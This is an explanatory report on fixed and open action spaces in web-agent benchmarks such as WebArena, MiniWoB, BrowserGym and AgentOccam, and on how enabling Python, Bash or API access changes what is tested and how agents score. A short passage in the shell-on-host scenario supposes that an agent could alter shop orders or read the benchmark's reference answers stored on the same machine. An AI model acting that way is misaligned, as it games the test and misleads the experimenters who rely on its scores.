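# Fixed and Open Action Spaces in AI Agent Benchmarks, and the Effect of Enabling Python or Bash

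## What an action space is and what it means to enable a tool

An agent benchmark tests whether an AI system can complete a task that takes many steps, such as changing an order in an online shop or fixing a bug in a program. The system being tested, called an agent, consists of a language model and a harness, the software that builds the model's prompts, offers it actions, runs them and manages its memory. A language model alone produces only text, so software has to turn that text into clicks, keystrokes or commands, and someone has to decide which of these the software will accept. The action space is the set of all actions that this software can produce from the agent's output during a test.

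A fictitious example shows how much that decision matters. A customer asks an agent, "How much did I spend in this shop in March?" The order history shows ten orders per page, and the seven orders from March are on pages two and three. The customer cancelled one of them, for $45.00, so the correct answer is the total of the other six, $263.39.

Real benchmarks contain similar questions. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* (2024) lists a WebArena task template for questions about how much the user spent on a category of goods in a given period.

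### The agent loop

Suppose first that the agent can only operate a web browser. The harness gives the model an observation containing the question, the address of the current page and a description of its contents. In WebArena, the description can be a screenshot, the page's HTML code or its accessibility tree, a compact outline in which each button, link and text field has a number. The model responds with text such as `click [1582]`, where 1582 is the number of the "My Orders" link. A function called the action mapping parses this text and sends the click to the browser. The harness then gives the model a description of the changed page, and the cycle repeats until the agent gives its answer or runs out of steps.

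If the model writes something that the mapping cannot parse, such as "open my orders please", nothing happens in the shop. Some frameworks, such as BrowserGym, then put an error message into the next observation so that the agent can correct itself (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024, *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*).

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) checks a written answer in one of three ways: it must equal the reference answer, contain it, or be judged by a second language model to mean the same thing. For tasks that change something on a site, a small program inspects the site's database or pages for the intended result. Because no grader compares the agent's clicks with a reference sequence, an experimenter can swap one action space for another and keep the tasks. An answer of $263.39 is correct however the agent arrived at it. However, some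 WebArena tasks count as solved only if the browser ends on a particular address, so an agent that never opens a browser cannot solve them.

### The formal definition

Researchers usually write the loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under incomplete information. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AgentOccam*, a paper about a web agent of that name, give it seven parts, ⟨O, S, A, P, R, p₀, γ⟩:

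- S is the set of states. A state is everything that is true of the shop and the browser at one moment, including orders on pages that the agent has not opened.
- O is the set of observations, the part of the state (plus instructions) that reaches the model. All six amounts are in the state from the start, but the agent sees ten orders at a time. Hence "partially observable".
- A is the set of actions.
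- P is the transition function. It takes a state and an action and gives the next state. In WebArena it is deterministic, so the same click in the same state always has the same result.
- R is the reward, here success or failure for the whole run.
- p₀ is the distribution of starting states, which in a benchmark amounts to the spread of tasks.
- γ, the discount factor, sets how much a later reward counts against an earlier one. It is normally 1, because the only reward comes at the end.

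The agent is a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ), which assigns a probability to each action aₜ at step t given the history of observations hₜ.

The action set enters this picture in more places than the letter A. It limits which states the agent can reach, since P accepts nothing else. It also enters the prompt. Yang and colleagues study agents of the form

π(g(aₜ) | hₜ) = π_LLM(aₜ | f(hₜ)),

where π_LLM is the bare language model, f turns the history into the text that the model reads, and g turns the model's text into an action. g is the action mapping. But f includes the instructions that explain the available actions, so a longer list changes what the model reads as well as what it can do, and a new tool can alter an agent's behaviour without the agent ever calling it. Finally, the action set fixes what counts as one step. A click uses up one step of the budget, and so may a twenty-line program.

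Yang and colleagues also count any unrecognised text as an action that leaves the state unchanged. Reserving the term for outputs that the mapping accepts is simpler and affects only how actions are counted.

### The first action lists

Early web benchmarks gave agents very short lists of actions. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *World of Bits*, introduced MiniWoB, a collection of miniature web pages, each with one small task. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, extended it to MiniWoB++. Their agent had two primitives, the field's term for the named entries in an action list: Click(e), for an element e of the page, and Type(e, t), where the text t had to come from the task description. Of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks, they kept the 40 that the agent could perform with these two primitives. Many of the others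 required special reasoning, such as solving an algebra problem. The action list therefore determined what was tested. It would also rule out the March question, because the agent could not type "263.39", which appears nowhere in the question.

An agent that can only click on elements cannot drag a slider. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) makes this point about many MiniWoB++ tasks and uses mouse and keyboard actions instead. The current MiniWoB++ software supports both element clicks and mouse and keyboard actions. Its documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Action Space*, says that picking a subset of the supported actions for a given experiment is common practice.

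| Benchmark | Group | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | Mouse, by screen coordinates | move, click, double-click, start drag, end drag, scroll up, scroll down |
| MiniWoB++ | Page elements | click an element; click an element and type a string; click an element and type a value from the task |
| MiniWoB++ | Keyboard and other | press a key or key combination, type a string, type a value from the task, do nothing |
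| WebArena | Basic | click, hover, type, press a key combination, scroll, do nothing |
| WebArena | Tabs | switch to a tab, open a tab, close a tab |
| WebArena | Pages | go back, go forward, go to an address |

WebArena also lets the agent identify an element by either its coordinates or its number. With numbers, the agent chooses where to click from n labelled items and doesn't need to know where anything is on the screen. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) gives all the methods it compares the same twelve actions. These are still WebArena's, except that a "stop" action carrying the final answer replaces "do nothing".

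### Actions inside the environment and tools beside it

If the agent also has a Python interpreter, it can add up the six amounts there, but nothing it does in Python affects the shop. Unlike a click, an auxiliary tool of this kind computes or looks things up outside the tested environment.

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the language model. This covers both a click command and a calculator, so the word "tool" alone does not distinguish them. The paper's division of tools by function is more useful. Perception tools collect information from the environment, action tools change its state, and computation tools don't have to do either. By the paper's account, a model that has only computation tools is arguably not an agent, since it neither perceives nor affects its surroundings.

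Some programs fall under all three headings. Wang and colleagues give the example of SQL, the database query language, which can calculate a square root, read a column of names or insert a new row. Bash, a command shell through which an agent can run programs and edit files, also falls under all three. It can add six numbers, download the order page or delete an order. Which of these it can do in a given test depends on where the shell runs and what it can access.

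Anthropic's developer documentation shows how much two shells can differ. The *Code execution tool* page describes Python and Bash running in a sealed container with no internet access. A developer can also give the model a second Bash tool that runs on the developer's own machine. The two do not share files or variables, and the documentation warns that Claude, Anthropic's model, sometimes confuses them. For the March question, the model can only do calculations in the sealed shell, but it may be able to access the shop through the other one. A results table labelled only "with Bash" therefore omits most of the tool condition, which is the exact set of actions and auxiliary tools that the experimenters enabled in that run.

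A tool can also be part of the environment instead of the action space. WebArena provides a calculator and a scratchpad as websites, so an agent has to click on the calculator's web page to add two numbers with it.

### The March question under four tool conditions

With clicks only, the agent opens the order history, finds the March orders on pages two and three, reads the amounts, leaves out the cancelled order and adds up the total in its own text. This tests navigation, reading, memory and arithmetic together, and the score does not separate them. Sometimes the wrong answer reveals the mistake, as when a total of $308.39 means that the agent counted the cancelled order. *SteP* (2023), a web agent with hand-written instructions for such tasks, tells the model to note each amount before leaving a page and to count cancelled orders as zero spending.

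**Clicks plus Python.** The clicks stay the same, but the agent now copies the six amounts into `sum([...])`, so the task no longer tests its arithmetic. This helps a little with six amounts and would help much more with two hundred. Python doesn't help the agent pick the right amounts, which seems to be the harder part of the real task. *Hippo* (2026) records eight attempts at the WebArena question about food-related spending in March 2023, all of which failed. In one, the agent counted only a cornbread mix from an order of mixed goods, at $11.43 without shipping, and missed a $7.99 cake topper.

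**The shop's API.** An application programming interface, or API, is a set of addresses (endpoints) at which a website sends programs structured data instead of pages. The agent requests the orders dated in March, drops the cancelled one and sums the rest in a few lines of code. It has to find its way around documentation instead of pages. WebArena's shop has 556 endpoints, too many to describe fully in one prompt, so *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave its agent a short list and a separate function for looking up the details of each endpoint. On tasks that the API could solve, a solution needed 2.1 API calls on average. Across WebArena, however, the agent took 7.8 steps per task and spent most of them fetching documentation, repairing its own errors or checking its results. The agent made its API calls by writing Python, so comparing it with an agent that only clicks tests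 two differences at once, how the agent gets the data and whether it can compute with it.

With **a shell on the machine that hosts the shop**, the agent can find the database, work out which table holds the orders and get the sum with a single query. This tests system administration rather than the ability to use a website. The customer's login may also no longer limit which orders the agent sees, as it does in the other conditions, so the agent would have to pick out the right customer itself. It could alter the orders if it has enough permissions, and read the reference answers if the experimenters keep them on the same machine.

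### Enabled and used

Enabling a tool makes it available to the model, which can call it or not at each step. According to Anthropic, Claude runs code for calculations that are long or need precision and answers simple arithmetic directly, so an agent with Python enabled might well add up the March orders without using Python.

Song and colleagues tested a hybrid agent that could browse, call an API or run other Python code at every step. It both browsed and called APIs in 77.7% of WebArena tasks, only browsed in 14.3% and only called APIs in 8.0%, with success rates of 42.0%, 25.0% and 40.0% respectively. These rates don't measure the value of each route, because the agent chose its route task by task and may have fallen back on browsing where the API was poor. The effect of the agent's choice is clearer in a task that asked for the email address of the contributor with the most commits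 (saved code changes) to a project. An agent limited to APIs succeeded with a single call. The hybrid agent could have made the same call, but it only tried to browse and ran out of steps after fifteen.

Enabling a tool has two effects to measure. The first is the average change in score over all runs, including those in which the agent ignores the tool. The second is the change on tasks where the agent uses it. Medical trials distinguish between offering a treatment and taking it for the same reason. Comparing scores with and without the tool gives the first effect directly. Measuring the second requires logs that show when the agent used the tool, and it must be estimated carefully because agents don't choose at random which tasks to use the tool on.

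The opposite mismatch also occurs. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write themselves notes after each task, in an environment that allowed only browsing. The notes kept recommending API calls, which the agents could not make. The prompt for writing the notes had not mentioned the restriction.

### Between fixed and open

A fixed action space is a closed list of primitives, and any output outside the list is an error. In an open action space, the agent can compose actions that nobody listed, usually by writing code or shell commands. Most designs fall between Liu and colleagues' two primitives and an unrestricted shell. In *WebOperator* (2025), the list changes with the page, so the agent can scroll only when the page is long enough and close a tab only when several are open. Yang and colleagues removed hovering, scrolling and tab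 handling from WebArena's list and added actions for taking notes and revising a plan, neither of which affects a website.

The length of the list doesn't reliably show whether an action space is fixed or open. Even a fixed list allows an unlimited number of different actions, because "type" accepts any string. The shop's 556 endpoints would make a long fixed list if the agent could call them only one at a time, with each result going back to the model. If the agent can call the same endpoints from Python, the action space is open, because the agent can write code that loops over every order, filters by date and feeds one result into the next request.

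## How BrowserGym gives different web benchmarks one set of actions

Early web benchmarks each had their own code for starting tasks, describing pages and carrying out actions. To test one agent on both MiniWoB and WebArena, a researcher had to install two systems and connect the agent to each by hand. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues argue that, as benchmarks multiplied, this incompatible code fragmented research on web agents and made fair comparison difficult. When two agents scored differently, the cause could be the agents or the software that carried out their clicks.

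Even two agents scored on the same benchmark could have had different actions available. Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUBE* that WebArena supplies websites, tasks and graders but lets the agent's designer decide how the agent operates the browser. WebArena comes with a basic set of actions, which researchers usually replace with their own.

BrowserGym is a Python framework that lets one agent run on many web benchmarks through the same interface. Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *WorkArena*, along with a new benchmark of 33 office tasks, such as sorting a list or ordering a laptop. The tasks use business software from ServiceNow, where most of the team worked. The team also connected BrowserGym to MiniWoB and WebArena. By the end of 2024, it covered six benchmarks and had a companion package, AgentLab, for building agents and running large experiments.

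### From the agent's text to a click

BrowserGym takes its interface from Gym, OpenAI's library for reinforcement learning. Calling `reset()` starts a task and returns the first observation. Calling `step()` with an action returns the next observation and a reward. The action is always a string of text.

To add a task, a benchmark's author mainly writes two methods. `setup()` brings the browser to the starting page and returns the goal. `validate()` runs after every action and checks whether the agent has finished. It receives the current page and the chat between user and agent, and it can query a database. It doesn't receive the action itself, so experimenters can swap action spaces, as they can in WebArena.

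In BrowserGym's base action space, the string is Python code, and BrowserGym runs it as written. The code can use `page`, an object from Microsoft's browser-automation library Playwright, which can do almost anything a program can do with a web page. It can also call one function to send the user a message and another to declare the task infeasible. For the March question, a single action could open pages two and three of the order history, read the rows, skip the cancelled order and add up the rest. But the observations that Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe have no field for printed output, so the code would have to send the total to the user itself.

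Running whatever code a model writes is risky, because Python can do much more than operate a browser. BrowserGym therefore accepts an optional function, `action_mapping`, which converts the agent's string into the Python code that BrowserGym will run. A researcher could write a mapping that accepts a few commands in a fixed format and translates each into trusted code. According to the BrowserGym API documentation, the default mapping is `HighLevelActionSet.to_python_code`, so a researcher who changes nothing gets a fixed list of actions.

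The `HighLevelActionSet` object holds this list. Its `describe()` method writes the part of the prompt that explains the primitives and their arguments to the model, with examples if the experimenter wants them. Its `to_python_code()` method turns a string such as `click('169')` into Playwright code. Both methods use the same list, so removing a primitive removes it from both the instructions and the accepted outputs. This makes it harder to repeat the mistake of giving agents that could only browse self-written notes that still included advice to use API calls.

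The fixed list is a filter that BrowserGym applies to an open action space. An agent could use Python to do anything it can do with the primitives, and an experimenter can remove the filter without rewriting the tasks. BrowserGym's documentation includes a "python" category in its table of primitives, marked "UNSAFE!" The experimenter chooses whether the action space is fixed or open, so readers can't tell which was used from the name "BrowserGym" in a results table.

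An action can fail at two points. The mapping may be unable to convert the string into code, for instance because the agent misspelled a primitive. Or the code may run but Playwright may be unable to perform the action, such as when another element covers the button. BrowserGym reports both kinds of error to the agent, and the task continues.

How much this helps depends on the model. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to order six laptops with certain software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet clicked on a checkbox, but the click failed because the checkbox's label was in the way. It identified the cause, clicked on the label instead and completed the order. GPT-4o tried to set the quantity by clicking on the "6" in a drop-down menu, which also failed. The action set included `select_option` for this purpose, but GPT-4o continued as if the quantity were already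 set, and ordered only one laptop.

### One upvote in four forms

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues illustrate the two levels of the action space with the task of upvoting a forum post. The upvote button is in a form that contains the number 17705. BrowserGym has given the button the identifier 169, and it is 121 pixels from the left of the screen and 197 from the top.

| Form | Action | What the agent has to know | If a pop-up covers the button |
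|---|---|---|---|
| Playwright code | `page.locator("form").filter(has_text="17705")`, then a click on the first button inside | How the page's HTML is organised | Error message |
| JavaScript, run through Playwright | A script that searches the forms for 17705 and calls `click()` on the button | How the page's HTML is organised | The upvote goes through anyway |
| Primitive with an identifier | `click("169")` | The identifier in BrowserGym's page description | Error message |
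| Primitive with coordinates | `mouse_click(x=121, y=197)` | Where the button is on the screen | The click lands on the pop-up |

If nothing covers the button, all four actions have the same result, and a grader that checks for the upvote would accept any of them. But the actions test different abilities. To write the Playwright or JavaScript version, the agent has to understand the page's HTML, which many agents never see because their harness gives them only the shorter accessibility tree. The two primitives don't require understanding the HTML, and with `click("169")`, as with WebArena's element numbers, the agent doesn't need to know where the button is either.

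The last column of the table shows another difference. A script can press a button that a person could not reach with a mouse, so an agent that writes JavaScript may get past an obstacle that human users would have to deal with. That success would mislead an experimenter who wants to know whether the agent can use a website as people do.

### The list of primitives

The 2024 version of the list has 32 primitives.

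| Category | Number | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Elements, by identifier | 10 | Click, double-click, hover, focus, fill or clear a field, press keys in it, choose from a menu, drag and drop, upload a file |
| Mouse, by coordinates | 7 | Move, press, release, click, double-click, drag and drop, upload a file |
| Keyboard | 5 | Press, hold or release keys, type or insert text |
| Tabs | 3 | Open, close or switch to a tab |
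| Navigation | 3 | Go back, go forward, go to an address |
| Other | 4 | Scroll, wait, send the user a message, declare the task infeasible |

The experimenter chooses which categories to switch on. In an example prompt for WorkArena, the agent gets the 20 primitives outside the mouse and keyboard categories. It can still press keys through one of the element primitives.

The list has also changed between versions. The older documentation doesn't include file uploads or the primitive for declaring a task infeasible. Release notes on Safety, a site that scans Python packages for vulnerabilities, show that the two upload actions were added later. Anyone repeating an experiment with "BrowserGym's actions" therefore needs to know the version as well as the categories.

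The best choice of action categories seems to depend on the benchmark. Drouin and colleagues gave a GPT-4o agent the coordinate actions as well as the element actions, and added each element's position to the page description so the agent could use the new actions. Its success rate rose from 68.2% to 72.6% on MiniWoB, where some tasks require clicking a precise point in an image, but fell from 45.5% to 41.2% on WorkArena. The standard errors were about 1 point on MiniWoB and 2 on WorkArena, so the rise is fairly clear but the fall could be chance. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the new actions from that of the longer page description.

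### Suggested settings for each benchmark

BrowserGym's developers suggest an action set, a number of seeds and a step limit for each benchmark, following the benchmark's own recommendations where they exist. A seed is a number that determines the random details of a task, such as which laptop the agent should order. Using several seeds gives several variants of the same task, except in WebArena, where tasks don't vary with the seed.

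| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Step limit | Runs per model in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | Miniature web pages | 125 | 10 | 625 (five seeds) |
| WebArena | Copies of a shop, a forum and other sites | 812 | 30 | 812 |
| VisualWebArena | Similar sites, with tasks that involve images | 910 | 30 | 910 |
| WorkArena L1 | Single operations in office software | 33 | 30 | 330 (ten seeds) |
| WorkArena L2 and L3 | Longer office workflows | 341 each | 50 | 235 each |
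| AssistantBench | Time-consuming questions about the live web | 214 | 30 | 181 (test set) |
| WebLINX | Recordings of people browsing | 31,586 | 1 | 2,650 (test set) |

WebLINX has a limit of one step because it uses recordings, which can't respond to the agent. The agent sees a moment from a recording and predicts what the person did next, and the grader compares the prediction with the recorded action. Changing the action space can therefore do more harm here than in the other benchmarks. An agent could write Python that would have had the same effect on the website and still get no credit, because the grader checks it only against the person's action.

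These settings are all optional. The suggested action set for MiniWoB can leave out the tab actions because its tasks take place on a single page, but an experimenter may include them. Safety also reproduces a code example in which the developers define a custom benchmark with only the element actions and a five-step limit.

The suggested step limits have also changed. Drouin and colleagues allowed 15 steps on every benchmark but noted that some WorkArena tasks might need more. According to the release notes on Safety's *Browsergym* page, version 0.11.1 set the limit for WebArena and VisualWebArena to 30. BrowserGym also has an option that lets the agent send several primitives in one step, so 30 steps can include far more than 30 clicks.

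### What the agent's designer still decides

BrowserGym standardises how actions reach the browser but leaves most of the harness to the agent's designer. It provides the page's HTML, its accessibility tree and a screenshot, and the designer chooses which of these the model sees and in what form. The full versions are often too long. An accessibility tree can exceed 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and the HTML can exceed a million. AgentLab can shorten prompts to a chosen length, for example by cutting off the bottom of the page. An agent with a tight limit may therefore never see a button that its action list allows it to click.

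The designer also decides what the agent remembers. A BrowserGym observation covers only the current page, apart from a list of the open tabs and the chat. In the March question, an agent that had moved to page three would no longer see the orders on page two unless the harness kept a record of them. AgentLab's default agent, GenericAgent, can include its previous actions, its previous reasoning or both in each new prompt.

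Drouin and colleagues measured how such choices can affect a score. When they removed the record of previous actions from an agent based on Llama 3, its success rate fell from 59.8% to 49.9% on MiniWoB and from 20.0% to 8.5% on WorkArena. The agent could still perform the same actions, so two agents with identical action lists can differ by ten points or more for other reasons. Both drops are larger than the changes GPT-4o showed with the coordinate actions, although the two models may not react alike.

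Adding GPT-4o's previous reasoning to its prompts lowered its WorkArena score from 45.5% to 42.4%, but the difference could be due to chance. Drouin and colleagues observed that agents with this kind of memory tended to stick to early decisions, including wrong ones. The order for one laptop instead of six was an example, since GPT-4o could read its earlier reasoning about setting the quantity to six.

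If GenericAgent can't find a properly formatted action in the model's reply, it asks the model again, and it gives up on the task after four failed attempts in a row. These retries happen before anything reaches BrowserGym, so they don't count towards the step limit. A harness that passed every faulty reply to the environment would use up a step each time. A model that often makes formatting mistakes could therefore score lower with that harness than with GenericAgent, even with the same action list and step limit.

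### The 2024 experiment

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues used BrowserGym to test six models on the six benchmark families with the same agent, GenericAgent. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1. These models and their scores are long outdated, but the experiment is still a good example of what a common interface makes possible and what it leaves unresolved. Model fees were about $3,600, excluding VisualWebArena.

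The researchers did not test every model on every benchmark. For VisualWebArena, they tested only the three models that accepted images. For WorkArena L3, the hardest of the office benchmarks, they ran a new test only on Claude. For the other models, they reused earlier results or skipped the test because they expected scores close to zero.

GPT-4o solved 31.4% of the tasks in WebArena, compared with 23.5% in an earlier experiment with a very similar agent and an older version of the model. With 812 tasks, a difference of 7.9 percentage points is too large to be chance. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues suggest that additional training had improved the model's reasoning. Another possibility they mention is contamination, meaning that the training data included material from the benchmark, which was public by then.

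Some of the gain could also come from the new agent's ability to reread all of its earlier reasoning, which the researchers had added to the previous configuration. The step limit may have changed as well. Drouin and colleagues report the same 23.5% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with a limit of 15 steps, whereas the new run allowed 30. If this is the run behind the comparison, some of the gain could come from tasks that the agent previously had too few steps to finish. That share is probably small, since Claude needed only 6.8 steps per WebArena task on average, but nobody reran the old version of GPT-4o under the new conditions.

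The other result comes from AssistantBench, where the best score was 6.9%, by o1-mini, compared with 27% for an agent on the benchmark's own leaderboard. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues explain that they built their agent and interface for a wide range of web tasks, while AssistantBench is mainly about finding information. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. The leaderboard's agent ran in a different harness, so the gap could be due to its actions, prompts, model or some combination. The researchers also acknowledge that AssistantBench was the only one of the six benchmarks where websites' bot defences got in the way, and an agent that was blocked less often would have had an easier test.

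Differences between models on the same benchmark within the experiment are fairly easy to interpret, because the agent and its actions were the same. The 23.5% and 27% results come from outside the experiment, so the common interface doesn't keep the other conditions the same in those comparisons.

### BrowserGym in 2026

BrowserGym and AgentLab both had new releases in January 2026. DepScope's *browsergym* page lists BrowserGym's version as 0.14.3. The official documentation, ServiceNow Research's *Welcome to BrowserGym’s documentation!* (2024), is out of date. It still has the version number 0.3 and names only MiniWoB++, WebArena and WorkArena.

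AgentLab's package page is a better guide. The developers describe AgentLab as the preferred way to run benchmarks such as WebArena. The step limits for the benchmarks from the 2024 experiment are unchanged. The page now also lists WebArena-Verified, with 812 tasks, and OSWorld, with 369 tasks on a desktop operating system, as supported, but it gives no step limit for OSWorld. GAIA, a set of research questions that the developers were already considering in 2024, is still labeled "soon".

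According to the same page, AgentLab normally runs certain WebArena tasks in a set order because one agent's changes to a site can make a later task impossible. Experimenters can turn this off to save time, but the developers warn that doing so might lower performance by 1–2%. A WebArena score can therefore depend on how the experimenter scheduled the runs, even with the suggested actions and step limit.

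Other projects have built layers on top of BrowserGym. Hugging Face's *BrowserGym Environment*, part of a collection of environments for training agents, gives the model five tools: `click`, `fill`, `send_keys`, `scroll` and `noop`, which does nothing. The software translates each call into a BrowserGym action string. This narrows the list of actions a second time. None of the five tools sends a message to the user, so an agent with only these tools could find the March total but could not report it through the chat.

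Some of BrowserGym's developers are now working on a broader standard called CUBE. Lacoste and colleagues credit BrowserGym with reducing fragmentation among web agents, but object that it covers only browser tasks, while coding and desktop benchmarks still have their own interfaces. They compare four benchmarks to show how much these interfaces differ. WebArena has browser actions that researchers can swap. SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing software bugs, supplies a shell. OSWorld prescribes mouse and keyboard actions with screen coordinates, and GAIA supplies no tools, so every research team has to build its own. Lacoste and colleagues call SWE-bench's action space a "fixed shell" because the benchmark always provides one, but the agent can write any command in it, so the action space is open.

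Like BrowserGym, CUBE provides default tools that researchers can change. Each benchmark must include a set of tools that works immediately, and researchers can replace them through the `tool_config` setting without modifying the tasks. The agent can request a list of the available tools at the start, so its designer doesn't have to know them in advance. As of 2026, the standard is at an early stage. The AI Alliance's *CUBE Wrapping Benchmarks Once Unlocking Agentic AI for Everyone* counts 307 published agent benchmarks, of which ten work with CUBE. If the standard spreads, researchers will be able to change the tools of a coding or desktop benchmark as easily as those of a web benchmark in BrowserGym, and readers will need to know the value of `tool_config` to interpret a score.

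## How changing the list of browser actions changes scores

An agent can solve more tasks when it has fewer actions to choose from. This finding dates to 2024, when Yang and colleagues raised a GPT-4 Turbo agent's success rate on WebArena from 16.5% to 43.1% by shortening the action list and cleaning up the page descriptions. They changed only the model's input (f in their formula) and the handling of its output (g). They kept the same model and added no second model, worked examples or search.

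The shorter list accounts for only part of this gain of 26.6 percentage points, and experiments with newer models have had mixed results.

### AgentOccam's shorter list

| Change | Primitives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Do nothing | It distracted the agent |
| Removed | Switch to, open or close a tab | Only a few tasks that span several sites need them |
| Removed | Go forward, go to an address | The agent is bad at remembering which address has which content |
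| Removed | Hover, press a key combination | They require a sense of mouse and keyboard that models don't learn from text |
| Removed | Scroll | Agents scrolled aimlessly when they couldn't see the link they needed |
| Added | `note` | The agent can record facts for later |
| Added | `stop` | The agent can end the task with an answer |
| Added | `go_home` | In tasks that span several sites, the agent can return to the page that lists them |
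| Added | `branch`, `prune` | The agent can split its plan into smaller plans and abandon one that fails |

Clicking, typing and going back stayed on the list. The agent could also choose an option from a drop-down menu by clicking it once.

The researchers' reason for removing "do nothing" is hard to reconcile with their own counts. The plain agent never used that action in 812 tasks, nor did it ever go forward, switch tabs or close a tab. Removing these four actions can only have helped by shortening the instructions.

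### Where the 26.6 points came from

Yang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one component and keeps the rest unchanged. They started with the plain agent and added one group of changes at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

| Version | What changed | Success rate | Gain in points | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | | 16.5% | | 6.2 |
| Shorter list | Actions | 25.9% | 9.4 | 13.3 |
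| No scrolling | Actions and observations | 31.7% | 5.8 | 12.7 |
| Cleaner page text | Observations | 37.1% | 5.4 | 12.0 |
| Excerpts from earlier pages | Observations | 38.2% | 1.1 | 8.6 |
| Planning | Actions and observations | 43.1% | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Only the first change, which accounted for about a third of the total, changed nothing but the action list. Even that change both removed actions and added `note`, `stop` and `go_home`. The plain agent could already stop, although its official list didn't include this action.

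To remove scrolling, the researchers had to show the agent the whole page at once, which increased the average observation from 1,652 to 3,376 tokens. The success rate rose from 33.0% to 52.8% on the forum and from 24.4% to 35.0% on the code-hosting site. The agent may have done better because it could no longer waste steps on scrolling, or because it saw more of each page.

The planning actions, branch and prune, had a surprisingly large effect given how little the agent used them. It branched 34 times and pruned 47 times, yet solved about 40 more tasks. The planning instructions may have changed the agent's behavior even when it used neither action. For example, it went back to an earlier page 339 times, up from 94. The change that added these actions also removed material about abandoned plans from the agent's history, which could have helped on its own.

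Yang and colleagues attribute the gain from the shorter list to the agent wasting fewer steps wandering around. But steps per task more than doubled, and clicks rose from 2,328 to 7,119. The actions they removed at this stage had made up only about 16% of the plain agent's actions, and most of those were attempts to go straight to a web address.

A repeat of the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash on 190 of the tasks suggests another explanation. Not counting stops, the plain Gemini agent performed 189 actions, or about one per task. The agent with the shorter list performed about eleven per task, and the success rate doubled from 11.6% to 23.2%. The plain agent seems to have given up almost immediately, so much of the gain may have come from persistence. Testing this would have required an agent with the long list and instructions to keep trying.

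In the repeat, GPT-4 Turbo also gained 11.6 points from the first change on these 190 tasks, so the benefit wasn't specific to one model. With the planning actions, GPT-4 Turbo solved 14 more tasks and Gemini only three more, even though GPT-4 Turbo used the actions 15 times and Gemini used them 102 times. This is an example of an interaction effect, the amount by which a tool condition's effect differs between models, but 190 tasks are too few to measure it well.

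Yang and colleagues also rewrote some of the code that performs clicks, because faulty interactions had caused some of the failures. They say they tested the plain agent in an identical web environment. If that environment didn't include the new code, part of the gain came from more reliable clicking.

One group of tasks, the 48 that span several sites, didn't benefit. The plain agent solved eight of them and the final version solved seven. The researchers had acknowledged that an agent might need tabs for these tasks.

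### Eight actions against fifteen

*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced 532 tedious tasks on four of WebArena's sites, such as adding up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts. Students who tried a sample of the tasks got 50.2% right, and their mistakes were mostly miscounting or overlooking an instruction.

A 2026 revision compares AgentOccam, which has eight actions, with a BrowserGym agent that has fifteen, including the tab actions, hovering, scrolling and going to a URL. The results with GPT-5 were as follows:

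| Site | Tasks | BrowserGym, 15 actions | AgentOccam, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 117 | 43.6% | 56.4% |
| Shop administration | 132 | 61.4% | 43.9% |
| Forum | 91 | 44.0% | 53.8% |
| Code hosting | 127 | 48.8% | 41.7% |
| Several sites | 65 | 35.4% | 21.5% |
| All | 532 | 48.3% | 45.1% |

The overall difference is 17 tasks, which could easily be chance. The 17.5-point difference on shop administration is too large to be easily explained by chance. It goes in the opposite direction from the difference on the shop, so testing only one of these sites would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

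The two agents differ in more than their action lists. The BrowserGym agent writes down information to remember at every step, while AgentOccam relies on summaries unless it uses `note`. This difference matters a lot in tasks designed to strain an agent's memory. Both agents had 50 steps, but the BrowserGym agent could perform several actions in each step and AgentOccam only one. The comparison therefore can't show whether a list of eight actions is better than a list of fifteen.

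The tasks that span several sites are the best evidence that removing actions lowered scores. With Claude Sonnet 4, the BrowserGym agent solved 38.5% of them and AgentOccam solved 3.1%. This difference of 23 tasks is about two thirds of the gap between the two agents across the whole benchmark. AgentOccam can move between sites only through the home page, which uses up steps and makes it easier to lose track of information. Its weaker memory probably also contributed to its low score.

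AgentOccam did better with the oldest model in the comparison, GPT-4o, solving 6.8% of the tasks compared with 3.4%. Newer models may be less distracted by unnecessary actions. This would fit the other results, but nobody has tested it by running the same agent on old and new models with both a long and a short list of actions.

### Python, a calculator, a scratchpad and a terminal

Miyai and colleagues also replaced BrowserGym's list of actions with Python code. On a subset of 102 tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 50.0% to 19.6%, with drops on all four sites. The more open action space led to a lower score even though the agent could in principle do everything it had done before and more.

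This preliminary trial was meant to help choose agents for the main experiment, and the researchers didn't analyse the failures. In BrowserGym, the agent's code has to find each button in the page's HTML, and the standard observations don't include printed output, which makes Python less useful for counting and adding. Both features may have contributed to the drop. A Python agent with printed output and better page descriptions might score much higher.

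In the calculator trial, the agent attempted 215 tasks that involved arithmetic, with and without being told that it could use WebArena's calculator website. Claude Sonnet 4 used the calculator 118 times but scored 33.0% either way. Many of these calculations were simple enough that it didn't need a calculator. GPT-5 used the calculator only twice, and its score fell from 50.2% to 47.4%, a drop of about six tasks. Two uses can't explain six failures, so the rest must be due to chance or to the extra sentence in the prompt.

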